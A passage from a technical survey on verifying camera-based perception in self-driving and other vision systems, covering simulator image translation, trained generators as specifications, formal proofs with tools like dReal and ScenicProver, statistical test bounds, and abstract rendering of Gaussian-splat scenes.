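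The blobs' values are also learned rather than chosen by a person, and a reviewer cannot tell from a list of them whether a kerb is in the right place. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* adds neural components to the blobs, so there is a trained network between the program and the image.

### Translating simulator frames

Another remedy is to keep the conventional simulator and pass each frame through a network that makes it look like a photograph. Lim and colleagues used a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. They guided it with added branches that take three inputs from the simulator: the rendered image, the distance to each surface, and the class of object at each pixel. They trained the branches on pairs of real and simulated frames.

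The translated frames looked far more realistic. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, fell from 101.3 to 12.7, where lower is better. The detectors benefited much less, with translation recovering 27% of the score DETR3D had lost on rendered frames, 26% of FCOS3D's loss and 15% of PETR's. Part of the remaining loss comes from the misplaced vehicles, which translation cannot correct.

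Realism scores are a poor guide to a network's behaviour. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) summarizes an experiment with two older translation networks. Measures that compare individual images correlated weakly with the behaviour of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping system. Even the two best had correlations of at most 0.3, and several correlated in the opposite direction from the one expected. The Fréchet inception distance did well for lane keeping but was inconsistent across tasks.

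Translation made a much larger difference for training. FCOS3D scored 6.9 on real images after training on rendered frames alone, 33.9 after training on translated frames, and 37.6 after training on real ones. Misplaced vehicles matter less in training because the labels come from the simulator and describe the simulated vehicles.

The translation can change what the image shows. Lim and colleagues call this semantic flipping, and Stocco's lecture mentions blended features and missing objects. If the network paints over a pedestrian, the simulated scene still contains one, so a detector that correctly reports an empty road fails the test. If the network makes a faint pedestrian clearer, a weak detector may pass.

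Making rendered images more realistic can make their labels less accurate. Lim and colleagues tried SDEdit, which makes small changes to the rendered picture. It kept the roads and shapes intact, but its output still looked simulated, with a distance of 57.2. They also tried T2I-Adapter, whose output was more realistic, with a distance of 22.1, but it lost thin structures such as lane markings, which would make it useless for testing a lane detector.

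Stocco describes a setup in which a second program, a semantic validator, checks each altered image before the driving system receives it. This helps only as far as the validator can recognize the objects. People can also check a sample, and if they find no changed labels in 300 randomly chosen frames, the true rate of changed labels is below about 1% at 95% confidence. A rate just under 1% may still be too high if the system under test fails on only 1% of scenes.

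### Generating video from a scene layout

The most radical remedy is to replace the conventional renderer. *Apollo World* (Baidu, 2026) describes a model that generates multi-camera video and matching LiDAR data. Its main input is a layout containing the road structure and the states of all road users. A scenario program could supply the starting layout, since a scene already contains positions, headings and object types. The model also accepts text prompts, and it can use Gaussian renderings instead of layouts where a reconstruction exists.

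Layouts let engineers test places that nobody has reconstructed, and the generator can draw vehicles that no artist has modelled. But a layout contains much less information than a rendered picture. Lim and colleagues point out that a box specifies where an object is, but not what it or its surroundings look like. The generator has to fill in the rest, which they consider a frequent cause of semantic flipping.

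The label is then correct only if the generator follows the layout. In a conventional renderer, geometry guarantees that a car 20 metres ahead appears at the right size and place. If a generator instead draws that car as if it were 22.5 metres away, a perfect distance estimator would answer 22.5 metres and violate the requirement to be within 2 metres of the value in the scene.

Safaei and colleagues used ten generators that drew still images from a map of object classes. In a separate test, three of them, all tuned to suit the steering network, failed a basic similarity check on all 36 images. The other generators' images were much closer to their targets. The researchers also tried to train some of the generators to preserve the evidence that the networks use, but found no significant improvement over ordinary training.

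*Apollo World* replaces the written behaviour of other road users as well as the renderer. After the starting scene, a trained model predicts how they respond to the tested car, and a conventional planner takes over if a predicted movement would cause a problem such as a collision. The software still has every road user's position, so the scenes have labels. But a reader can no longer tell when another car will brake by reading a description of its behaviour.

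In R(s, h), R is now a neural network, and h includes its weights and initial random noise. The same scene can produce many images. This is useful for estimating g(s) over a range of appearances, but the training data determine that range, and the program does not describe it. Retraining the generator can change g(s) for every scene even though the program stays the same, so each new version needs a new set of matched real images.

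## Trained image generators as the specification

When the renderer is a neural network, a verification tool can analyse it together with the network under test. Some researchers therefore use a trained generator as the specification instead of a scenario program. The perception system must give the right answer on all, or nearly all, images the generator can produce.

A trained generator G maps a vector z to an image G(z). In a generative adversarial network (GAN), G learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses each training image into a few numbers, and a decoder, which later serves as G, learns to rebuild the image from them. Training determines how each number in z affects the image, unless the developers use labelled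 data to fix the number's meaning.

This approach has two strong advantages. Developers can train G on camera images, so it can learn changes that nobody knows how to program. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) give the example of a street sign under varying amounts of snow, which would be hard to describe with a simple formula. The approach also allows proofs. Testing with Scenic, by contrast, yields only individual successes and failures, as Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) point out in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*.

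### Joining the generator to the tested network

The output of G has the same format as the input of N, so an engineer can connect the two into a single network, N(G(z)), whose only input is z. A verification tool can then bound the output over a whole region of z. The tool needs the weights of every layer, which a trained generator provides and a black-box game engine doesn't.

Here is an invented example with one layer in each network. A camera looks at a strip of road 1 metre wide with a painted line on it. The position of the line is z, from 0 to 1 metre, and G draws an image of two pixels:

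x₁ = max(0, 1 − 2z) and x₂ = max(0, 2z − 1).

The left pixel is bright when the line is on the left, and the right pixel is bright when it is on the right. N estimates the position of the line as

N(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 − 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and the requirement is |N(G(z)) − z| ≤ 0.2.

The simplest verification method replaces every number with an interval. If z lies between 0 and 1, so do x₁ and x₂, and N lies between 0.1 and 1. The error N − z then lies between −0.9 and 1, a range too wide to be useful. It is this wide because intervals ignore how the quantities depend on one another. They allow both pixels to be fully bright at once, which G never generates, and N to be 1 while z is 0.

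Splitting the region into ten cells of width 0.1 solves this. If z lies between 0 and 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1, x₂ is 0, and N lies between 0.1 and 0.18. The error is therefore between 0 and 0.18, which is within the tolerance. The same calculation succeeds on the other nine cells, so ten short calculations prove the requirement for infinitely many positions of the line.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the requirement would be false, and z = 0 would be a counterexample, because N outputs 0.1 there. With a tolerance of 0.12, it would be true, but proving it would require forty cells rather than ten. A tool that ran out of time before checking them all would have to return "unknown".

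The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input is divided into ten parts, a vector z with four entries needs 10,000 cells, and one with 100 entries needs 10^100. Practical tools use tighter bounds than plain intervals and split cells only where necessary, but they still work best when z has few entries.

### Global robustness over generated digits

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, wanted a specification that went beyond small balls around known images. They used one GAN for each handwritten digit c, with z drawn from a normal distribution, and defined two properties. A classifier N is globally correct, up to an error rate δ, if for every digit c

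P[N(G_c(z)) = c] ≥ 1 − δ.

It is globally robust if, for every digit c,

P[N(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z] ≥ 1 − δ.

The second property combines a universal claim about the neighbourhood of each z with a probabilistic claim about z itself. The distance ε is measured between values of z, so a neighbouring image can show the same digit in slightly different handwriting, even if many pixels differ.

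Global correctness is easy to estimate by random sampling. Fijalkow and Gupta drew values of z and counted the correct answers. With 10,000 draws, this method gives the proportion correct to within about one percentage point. They compared a GAN trained on ordinary digits with one also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

| Classifier | Test set | Ordinary GAN | GAN trained on altered digits |
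|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training set | 99.80% | 99.38% | 93.80% |
| Large, training set with altered digits | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |

The usual test set can't tell these classifiers apart, but the second GAN separates them by almost four points.

Estimating global robustness would have taken too long to be practical. Checking one neighbourhood took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and a decent estimate needs tens of thousands of checks. At a minute each, 10,000 checks would take about a week for one classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for violations, meaning pairs of nearby values of z whose images the classifier labelled differently, and found them in less than a minute.

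The expected answer in these tests is the digit that G was supposed to draw. Like the networks that translate simulator frames, G sometimes draws something else, a problem called label drift. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. The other four were "rubbish" or looked like a different digit. A tool that required the expected answer for every z would therefore reject even a perfect classifier.

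The allowance δ deals with this, and Fijalkow and Gupta suggest that 96% is enough to match human perception. If so, a higher score isn't necessarily better, because a classifier at 99% may match G's labels on images that people would read differently. The sample is too small to settle this, since four bad images in 100 are compatible with a true share from 1% to 10%. Label drift may also explain part of the drop on the second GAN, because a sheared and rotated digit is easier to misread.

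A result that depends on G could change with a different generator. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs in the same way on separate halves of a larger collection of digits, and every classifier scored nearly the same with both. This shows that it matters little which images from one collection are used for training. It is weaker evidence that the GANs cover real handwriting, because two networks with the same design and training procedure could leave out the same kinds of digits.

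### Proofs over distances and angles

Serrano and colleagues gave z a plain meaning by having their generator draw a lane marking as seen from a vehicle at a given distance d and yaw angle θ. They trained the generator on 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, reduced to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels and labelled with d and θ. Their network estimates d, and its estimate had to be within 25 centimetres of the true distance.

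They divided distances from 0.37 to 3 metres and angles from about −2° to 10° into 400 cells and checked each one with dReal, the solver that Kim and colleagues later used to search driving data. dReal proved the requirement for 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%) and reached no answer for 126 (32%). The checks took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once.

A counterexample here is a distance and an angle, so software can use it without anyone looking at the image. An engineer could render the same configuration in AirSim to check whether the network fails there too. A proof is harder to check this way because it covers infinitely many generated images, and the network may still fail on a simulator image that differs slightly from G's version. Serrano and colleagues call their guarantee correctness "modulo the learned decoder". Their generator's images had a structural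 similarity of 0.823 to the originals.

In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added random gaps to the marking and let the autoencoder learn another input for the width of the gap. This input is supposed to change only the gap, because the label d would no longer fit the image if the line also moved. They had to limit the size of the encoder to keep the two kinds of input separate. With a different estimator and a tolerance of 50 centimetres, they proved 37% of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

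### Learned changes to a known image

Wu and colleagues returned to single images but replaced the pixel ball with a set of learned changes. Their generator, the decoder of an autoencoder, takes a photograph x as well as z. For each x, two further networks supply a centre μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the specification covers every image of the form

G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

A generator trained on pairs of clear and foggy images defines a set of foggy versions of a clear image x. The classifier must give every image in this set the same label as x.

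The main technical obstacle was the last layer of G. Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values within a fixed range, while the most precise verification tools were built for functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues work around this as follows:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and try to prove the requirement for everything between them. A proof also holds for the real network, because the curve lies between the lines.
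2. If the tool finds a counterexample instead, check it against the real curve. If it is genuine, stop.
3. If it is spurious, add a bound made of two line segments that rules it out, and try again.

This moderately increased the largest δ that the tool could prove, for example from 0.139 to 0.157 on average for one pair of networks. The table shows the number of images, out of 100 correctly classified ones, for which Wu and colleagues could certify the classifier within 20 minutes per image. The first four rows are for handwritten digits and the last two for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

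| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The proofs are exact, but it is hard to say what they cover. A δ of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation of the values the autoencoder has learned for that image, and a reader can't tell from this number how thick the fog is. Wu and colleagues note that the scale differs between images and between generators, so the rows of the table can't be compared with one another. The sets are also small. If z has one entry and follows a standard normal distribution, it lies within 0.1 of the centre only 8% of the time and within 0.5 only 38% of the time. With more entries, these shares are lower.

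Certification revealed a difference between classifiers that sampling had missed. Wu and colleagues trained digit classifiers in several ways and tested them on sheared digits from the generator. Two had almost the same accuracy on these images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the tool could certify the first on only 37.0% of the images tested and the second on 73.8%. Some of this difference may reflect how easy each network is to analyse, because an image counts as uncertified if the tool runs out of time.

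Wu and colleagues admit that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that mismatches between specification and reality are common in formal verification and often unavoidable. They say people should review both the learned changes and the counterexamples, much as verification teams in industry keep revising specifications with product teams. They add that a failed proof is useful because the counterexample exposes a fault in either the classifier or the generator.

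The first reply is fair, since a scenario program and its renderer also differ from reality. The second works well for bad images, because a reviewer can reject an implausible snowstorm, but less well for images the generator never produces. Those images can't appear among the counterexamples or the samples, and their absence makes the requirement easier to prove.

### Images the generator leaves out

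GANs are prone to this fault. A generator can fool the discriminator by drawing a few kinds of image well and ignoring the rest, which is called mode collapse.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) connects a GAN that generates runway images to a taxiing network and proves that the plane stays on the runway from a large set of starting states. The paper measures the GAN's coverage by recall. For each training image, a verification tool finds the closest image the GAN can generate for the same position and heading, and recall is the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. One candidate generator had clearly lower recall than another and left out large parts of the centreline dashes.

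Katz and colleagues also used recall when choosing the range for the entries of z. The GAN often drew flawed images when an entry was near the edge of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, and recall hardly changed. Removing bad images always risks removing good ones too, and nobody would notice the loss without a measure of coverage.

However, recall measures G only against the images the developers collected. Katz and colleagues collected theirs on one 200-metre stretch of runway. In Fremont and colleagues' tests of TaxiNet, the plane veered off at an intersection far from the start of the runway. If the training images contain no intersection, a generator can have perfect recall without producing one.

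*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) states what would be needed as an explicit assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real image of state s under conditions ω, such as the lighting. For every s and ω there must be a z such that

‖h(s, ω) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

This assumption is much weaker than assuming that G reproduces the camera exactly. If it held, a proof that also allowed for every pixel change of size ε would cover the real camera. But because the assumption applies to every image the camera could take, a collection of real images can't confirm it. The collection can only refute it for a given ε, by including an image that G can't approximate.

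### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

Serrano and colleagues considered scaling the main drawback of their method, and the taxiing work made several simplifications because of it. According to ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey images of 8 by 16, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced their original GAN with a smaller network that imitates it. The controller steered only once per second. Correcting course more often normally improves steering, but the extra steps add error to the bounds, which shrinks the area that the tools can prove safe.

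Verification tools have since improved a great deal. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included three sets of problems in which a generator feeds another network. One uses the taxiing GAN, and another uses the sheared digits of Wu and colleagues. In the third, a GAN takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four inputs for the surroundings, and generates an image of the view. Its images measure up to 64 by 64 pixels, and the combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

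The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems, most of which involve no generator. The winning tool settled 3,164 problems, and the runner-up, which its developers had built in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

The vehicle problems do not yet amount to a test of a perception system. They allow z to vary only within small ranges. The network that estimates the distance is the discriminator, which was trained alongside the generator, so a proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other. An independent detector might estimate a different distance from the same image.

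These problems also use older kinds of generators than the diffusion models that now produce the most realistic images. Testing against a diffusion model is straightforward because a tester only needs its images, and Lim and colleagues did this when they ran detectors on translated simulator frames. A proof is much harder because a diffusion model applies a large network many times in a row, and the bounds would have to remain useful through every step. The model also usually starts from thousands of random numbers instead of a handful.

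### Inputs with a physical meaning

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett instead moved towards smaller generators with clearer inputs. They object that the noise in a GAN has no direct physical meaning, so a box of noise values doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. Their generator takes a state s, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a vector z whose entries are all physical quantities, such as the lighting, so a box of values for z is a range of physical conditions.

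The design also guards against label drift. The main layers determine the image's geometry from the state. The conditions enter only near the end, where they rescale and shift whole channels of the image, so they can change its appearance but can hardly move an object.

The generators are tiny and train in under a minute. On colour images of a road from CARLA, a generator with 29,000 parameters reached a structural similarity of 0.823 to images it had not seen, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with 3.86 million.

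Akinwande and colleagues ran their proofs on an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Their procedure first simulates many runs from each cell to look for failures, then tries several kinds of bounds on the remaining cells.

| Generator and method | Proved safe | Contains a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
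|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row had not yet been analysed. Some of the failures may be unavoidable, because a car that starts too close and too fast cannot stop in time, whatever its camera shows.

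The result in the second row is complete, but it applies to a poor generator. The grey GAN's images had a similarity of only 0.449 to the simulator's, and Akinwande and colleagues observe that such GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. The result in the third row is less complete but more informative, because the images are closer to those the system would receive in the simulator.

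The tested network still has to be simple. With about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network that misjudged distances by 38 centimetres on average. It verified only 10 for a larger, more accurate network, which had an average error of 17 centimetres and used attention, the mechanism behind most current vision models.

Other researchers have removed the noise. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that draws exactly one image for each state, in a braking task and three simple control games. Such a generator is easier to verify, but as Akinwande and colleagues point out, it leaves out all variation in the surroundings. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses no trained generator. It splits a scene into its objects,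 calculates how each one moves in the image, and bounds every pixel of the reassembled picture. So far this works for simple games such as balancing a pole on a cart.

A generator with physical inputs needs training images labelled with the exact value of each input, such as the lighting, and these are far easier to get from a simulator than from a real street. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested theirs only on simulated frames. Someone has to choose the physical quantities and their ranges, as in a scenario program, and the generator becomes a small copy of the simulator that a verification tool can analyse. It no longer learns from real images the changes that nobody knew how to program, which was the main attraction of the early proposals. It also inherits the simulator's rendering gap and adds its own errors, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects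 it to the camera it replaces.

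## Proofs and probability bounds over a scenario program

Verification through a trained generator covers the images that the generator produces. An engineer who keeps the scenario program and its original renderer can instead test the system on random scenes and calculate a lower bound on how often it succeeds. Researchers have also begun to combine these test results with proofs about parts of a system, and to compute bounds that contain every image a renderer can produce over a range of scenes.

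### What a clean series of tests proves

Suppose a system meets its requirement on a random scene from a program with probability p. Then n independent tests all succeed with probability pⁿ. If p were so low that pⁿ fell below some small number a, a series without failures would be very unlikely. After such a series, the engineer can conclude with confidence 1 − a that

p ≥ a^(1/n).

With 3,000 clean tests and a = 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/3000) = 0.9977. The system therefore succeeds on at least 99.77% of the program's scenes, at 99.9% confidence. This is the probabilistic claim with δ = 0.0023. The confidence level means that if many engineers used this method, at least 99.9% of them would get a correct bound.

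If some tests fail, the more general Clopper-Pearson bound applies, which is the lowest p at which a result at least this good still has probability a. One failure in 3,000 tests lowers the bound from 99.77% to 99.69%.

Such a series can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails only in a region of scenes with probability 1 in 10,000, then 4,000 tests miss the region with probability 0.9999^4000 = 0.67. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the success probability is at least 99% takes about 690 tests without a failure. Showing that it is at least 99.9% takes about 6,900, and at least 99.99% about 69,000.

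The formula requires independent scenes drawn from the program's distribution, so runs chosen by a search for failures don't count. The engineer also has to fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who recalculates the bound after every test and stops when it looks good will tend to stop after a lucky streak.

Even a valid bound holds only for the program's distribution. The 3,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.23%, and all of those failures could happen in the rain. If it rains in a tenth of the program's scenes, the system could fail on 2.3% of rainy scenes, which would be its overall failure rate in a place where it always rains.

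The bound also holds only for the simulator's images. For the BMW prototype that monitored car interiors, results on rendered and real images disagreed about 11% of the time. With a disagreement that large, the difference between test results of 99.77% and 99.99% hardly matters.

### Components and contracts

Developers who test a system only as a whole also have to repeat all the tests after retraining the perception network, even if the controller and brakes haven't changed. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a tool that splits a system into components, collects evidence about each one, and calculates a bound for the whole system. A Scenic program still describes the environment.

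The main example is an automatic emergency brake with three components. In the perception system, a radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance to the car ahead, and a filter outputs the median of the three readings. The control system commands full braking when this distance is too small, and the actuator applies the brakes. For each component, the engineer declares its inputs, its outputs, the quantities it senses and the actions it can take. The implementation can be readable code or a black box.

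The engineer then writes assume-guarantee contracts, each a pair (A, G) in which A is an assumption about a run and G is a guarantee. A run satisfies the contract if G is true or A is false. For the laser, A is that there is no rain or snow, and G is that every reading lies within 0.1 metres of the true distance. In rain, A is false, so the laser satisfies this contract whatever its readings are.

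ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- **Tests.** The tool runs simulations and calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound.
- **Proofs.** The engineer supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. The contract then holds with probability 1. This works for components written in a small part of Scenic that has arithmetic, minimum, maximum and rounding but no loops.
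- **Assumptions.** The engineer enters a probability and a confidence directly, for instance from a manufacturer's specification.

A proof can bound the median filter's error without a model of the camera. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true value, the median of the three readings is too, however wrong the camera is.

To combine contracts for different components, ScenicProver adds up the failure probabilities. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least

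p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Bounds of 98% and 99% combine to give a bound of 97%. The confidences multiply because Vin and colleagues assume the pieces of evidence are independent. The engineer may also have to prove that the combined contracts imply the requirement for the whole system, such as never coming too close to the car ahead.

### The weak merge rule

Vin and colleagues also introduce a rule called weak merge, for two contracts that cover different conditions. Let q be the probability that the assumption A₁ holds. If the first contract holds with probability at least p₁ when A₁ is true, and the second holds with probability at least p₂ when A₁ is false, the merged contract holds with probability at least

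q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

Suppose 60% of a program's scenes are dry, a proof covers the dry scenes, and tests give a bound of 95% for the wet ones. The merged bound is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 98%. The merged contract ensures only that one of the two guarantees holds, so merging is most useful when both contracts have the same guarantee.

An engineer rarely knows q exactly. ScenicProver therefore draws scenes from the program, counts each dry scene as a pass without simulating it, and simulates only the wet ones. With 400 simulations spread across wet and dry scenes, an engineer gets a bound of at most 98.3% at 99.9% confidence. If the proof covers the dry scenes, the engineer can use all 400 simulations on wet scenes and count about 600 dry scenes as passes too. If every simulation passes, the 1,000 passes give a bound of 99.3%. This saves time only if the tool can determine from the starting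 scene whether the proof applies.

### Emergency braking

In the braking study, the assumed specifications cover the radar when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and the laser when the weather is clear. Both conditions hold in about 35% of the scenes. For these scenes, Vin and colleagues proved from the specifications that the perception system is accurate. They spent eight hours simulating the other scenes and, for comparison, another eight hours simulating scenes of all kinds.

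| | Tests on all scenes | Proof for 35%, tests on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulations | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Simulations with an inaccurate reading | 220 | 197 |
| Passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Bound for the perception system | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last two rows differ by one percentage point because Vin and colleagues assumed at least a 99% probability that the brakes work as specified. The confidence for the whole system is 99.8%.

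The paper describes the left-hand column as testing the system as a whole, but the published logs show tests of the perception system, combined with the same assumption about the brakes. A run counted as a failure if a single reading was off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car kept its distance. Testing directly whether the car came too close might have given a higher bound.

If the sensors always met their specifications, failures could occur only in the scenes that the proof does not cover. About 5.4% of the simulations of those scenes failed, so the failure rate over all scenes should have been about 3.6%, or roughly 128 failures in the left-hand column. The logs contain 220, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken the specifications that the proof assumes, or the two series may have differed in some other way.

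With 128 failures, the bound in the left-hand column would have been about 94.4%, nearly as high as the 94.59% on the right. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from this unexplained difference, not from the free passes. The same problem affects the paper's claim that the new method achieved more in 15 minutes than the old one did in eight hours.

The bound also covers emergency braking only up to a set speed. The contract for the whole car guarantees a distance of more than 5 metres, but only if neither car's speed ever exceeds 5.4, which is about 19 km/h if the program uses Scenic's normal unit of metres per second. A run in which either car goes faster satisfies the contract automatically, whatever the distance.

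### A drone in the wind

In the drone study, a drone flies along a wall in the simulator AirSim. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must move closer to either when it is far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with motion sensor data. The assumed specifications limit the error of both estimates to 0.3 metres if satellite reception is good and the wind is light. Together with a similar assumption about how the drone follows commands in wind, they cover 53% of the scenes.

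Testing the whole drone for eight hours produced 1,752 runs without a failure, which gives 99.9% confidence that the success rate is at least 99.61%. With the proof, the tool needed to simulate only scenes outside the specified conditions. It simulated 1,738 of these without a failure and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because the proof covered them. The total of 3,718 passes raises the lower bound to 99.81% at the same confidence, which cuts the maximum failure rate by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

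However, the automatic passes depend on the specifications always holding. If the specifications failed in one of every 270 scenes to which they apply, and each failure broke the requirement, the advantage over ordinary testing would disappear. The engineer can enter a lower probability for an assumption, as Vin and colleagues did for the car's brakes but not for the drone. A reviewer should therefore read the assumptions along with the final percentage. ScenicProver makes this fairly easy, because it prints a tree that traces the result back to each test, proof and assumption.

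The proofs are becoming faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing those for the braking study by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contract and Lean checks the proof, so an engineer does not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

Neither study tested a neural network on rendered images. Vin and colleagues modelled every distance and position sensor as the true value plus an error. The camera in the braking example represents a machine learning system, but the experiment simulates its output as the true distance plus a little random noise. The drone's visual odometry also gets its position from the simulator. The bounds therefore depend on how well these error models describe real sensors, and not on the renderer.

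ScenicProver could test a real detector on rendered images, because it accepts black boxes. The guarantee would still apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

### Bounds for a moving camera

A proof about a perception network could also show that the network passes on a range of scenes without testing each one, but it would have to cover every image the renderer can produce from those scenes. Most work on such proofs varies only the camera's position or angle.

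For a flat surface, a formula gives the image after a camera movement. Durand and colleagues, who certified few images from a runway classifier in this way, also tested networks that recognize traffic signs. They certified none of 100 images for rotations of up to 5° or shifts of up to 1 metre in any direction, although their tool ran out of time on 178 of the checks. Turning the camera also brings areas into view at the edge of the picture that a single photograph does not show. The researchers filled these areas with black. Mirroring the image there instead did not change the result for traffic signs.

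Scenes with depth need more information. MetaRoom, a benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, uses a dense cloud of 3D points from indoor scenes to calculate what the camera would see. The networks have four or six layers and receive images of 32 by 56 pixels. The camera moves by only about 0.01 mm in either direction, or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 ranges of this size.

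### Rendering a range of scenes at once

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, calculate bounds for scenes made of Gaussian splats, the soft-edged coloured blobs that software fits to photographs. An ordinary splat renderer determines the colour of a pixel in four steps:

1. It converts the position of each blob from world coordinates to camera coordinates.
2. It projects the blob onto the image plane.
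3. It calculates how opaque the blob is at that pixel.
4. It blends the colours of all blobs, with those in front hiding those behind.

The abstract version starts with a range of camera positions instead of a single one. At each step, it computes a lower and an upper bound on every quantity. Each bound is a linear function of the inputs or a combination of several such functions. The output is a lower and an upper colour for each pixel, and the pixel's colour in every image from that range of positions is guaranteed to lie between them.

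Two of the operations make the bounds much too wide if the software handles them naively. One is in step 3, which inverts a matrix that describes the blob's shape. For a long, thin blob, a tiny change in the matrix can change the inverse greatly. Li and colleagues replace the usual formula for the inverse with a series of additions and multiplications plus a bound on the remainder. In one example, this reduced the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 that they found by sampling.

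They also refitted a scene with a penalty on thin blobs, which tightened the bounds considerably. The refitted scene is a slightly different model of the same place, so an engineer has to check again that it matches the photographs.

Step 4 is difficult because the order of the blobs may depend on the camera position. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, gives an example with two white blobs of opacity 0.8 and 0.5. Their depths are x and x + 1, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. A naive method computes separate depth ranges of −1 to 1 and 0 to 2, which overlap, so it allows either blob to be in front. It then lets the front and back opacities vary independently between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest brightness is then 0.5 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.6, and the highest is 0.8 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white.

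The solution is to compare the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. Let aᵢ be the opacity of blob i, cᵢ its colour, and Fⱼᵢ a number that is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. The colour of the pixel is

Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − aⱼFⱼᵢ).

In the example, the difference between the depths is always 1, so the software can determine that the blob with opacity 0.8 is in front. The brightness is exactly 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

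The method can handle large scenes. Li and colleagues took 20 minutes to calculate bounds for a 160 by 160 pixel image of an airport with 878,217 blobs. But the bounds can be loose. For one range of camera positions at the airport, the average gap between the lower and upper colours was 0.64, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart, while random sampling found a gap of 0.07. Sampling misses some extreme images, but probably not enough to explain a ninefold difference.

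Splitting the range into smaller parts gives tighter bounds but takes longer. For a 10-metre camera movement past a row of trees, using 100 parts took 48 minutes and gave an average gap of 0.47, while using 200 parts took 82 minutes and gave an average gap of 0.41. Sampling found a gap of 0.18.

### Certifying networks on the bounded images

Ji and colleagues used an existing verification tool to pass these bounds on to neural networks. In their main experiment, a camera circles an object and a classifier has to name it correctly. They divided the circle into small intervals and tried to prove the classifier's answer correct throughout each one. Some scenes consist of splats, and the others are neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that give the colour and density at each point in space.

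| Object and type of scene | Intervals on the circle | No error found by sampling | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Car, splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Truck, splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Airplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 h |

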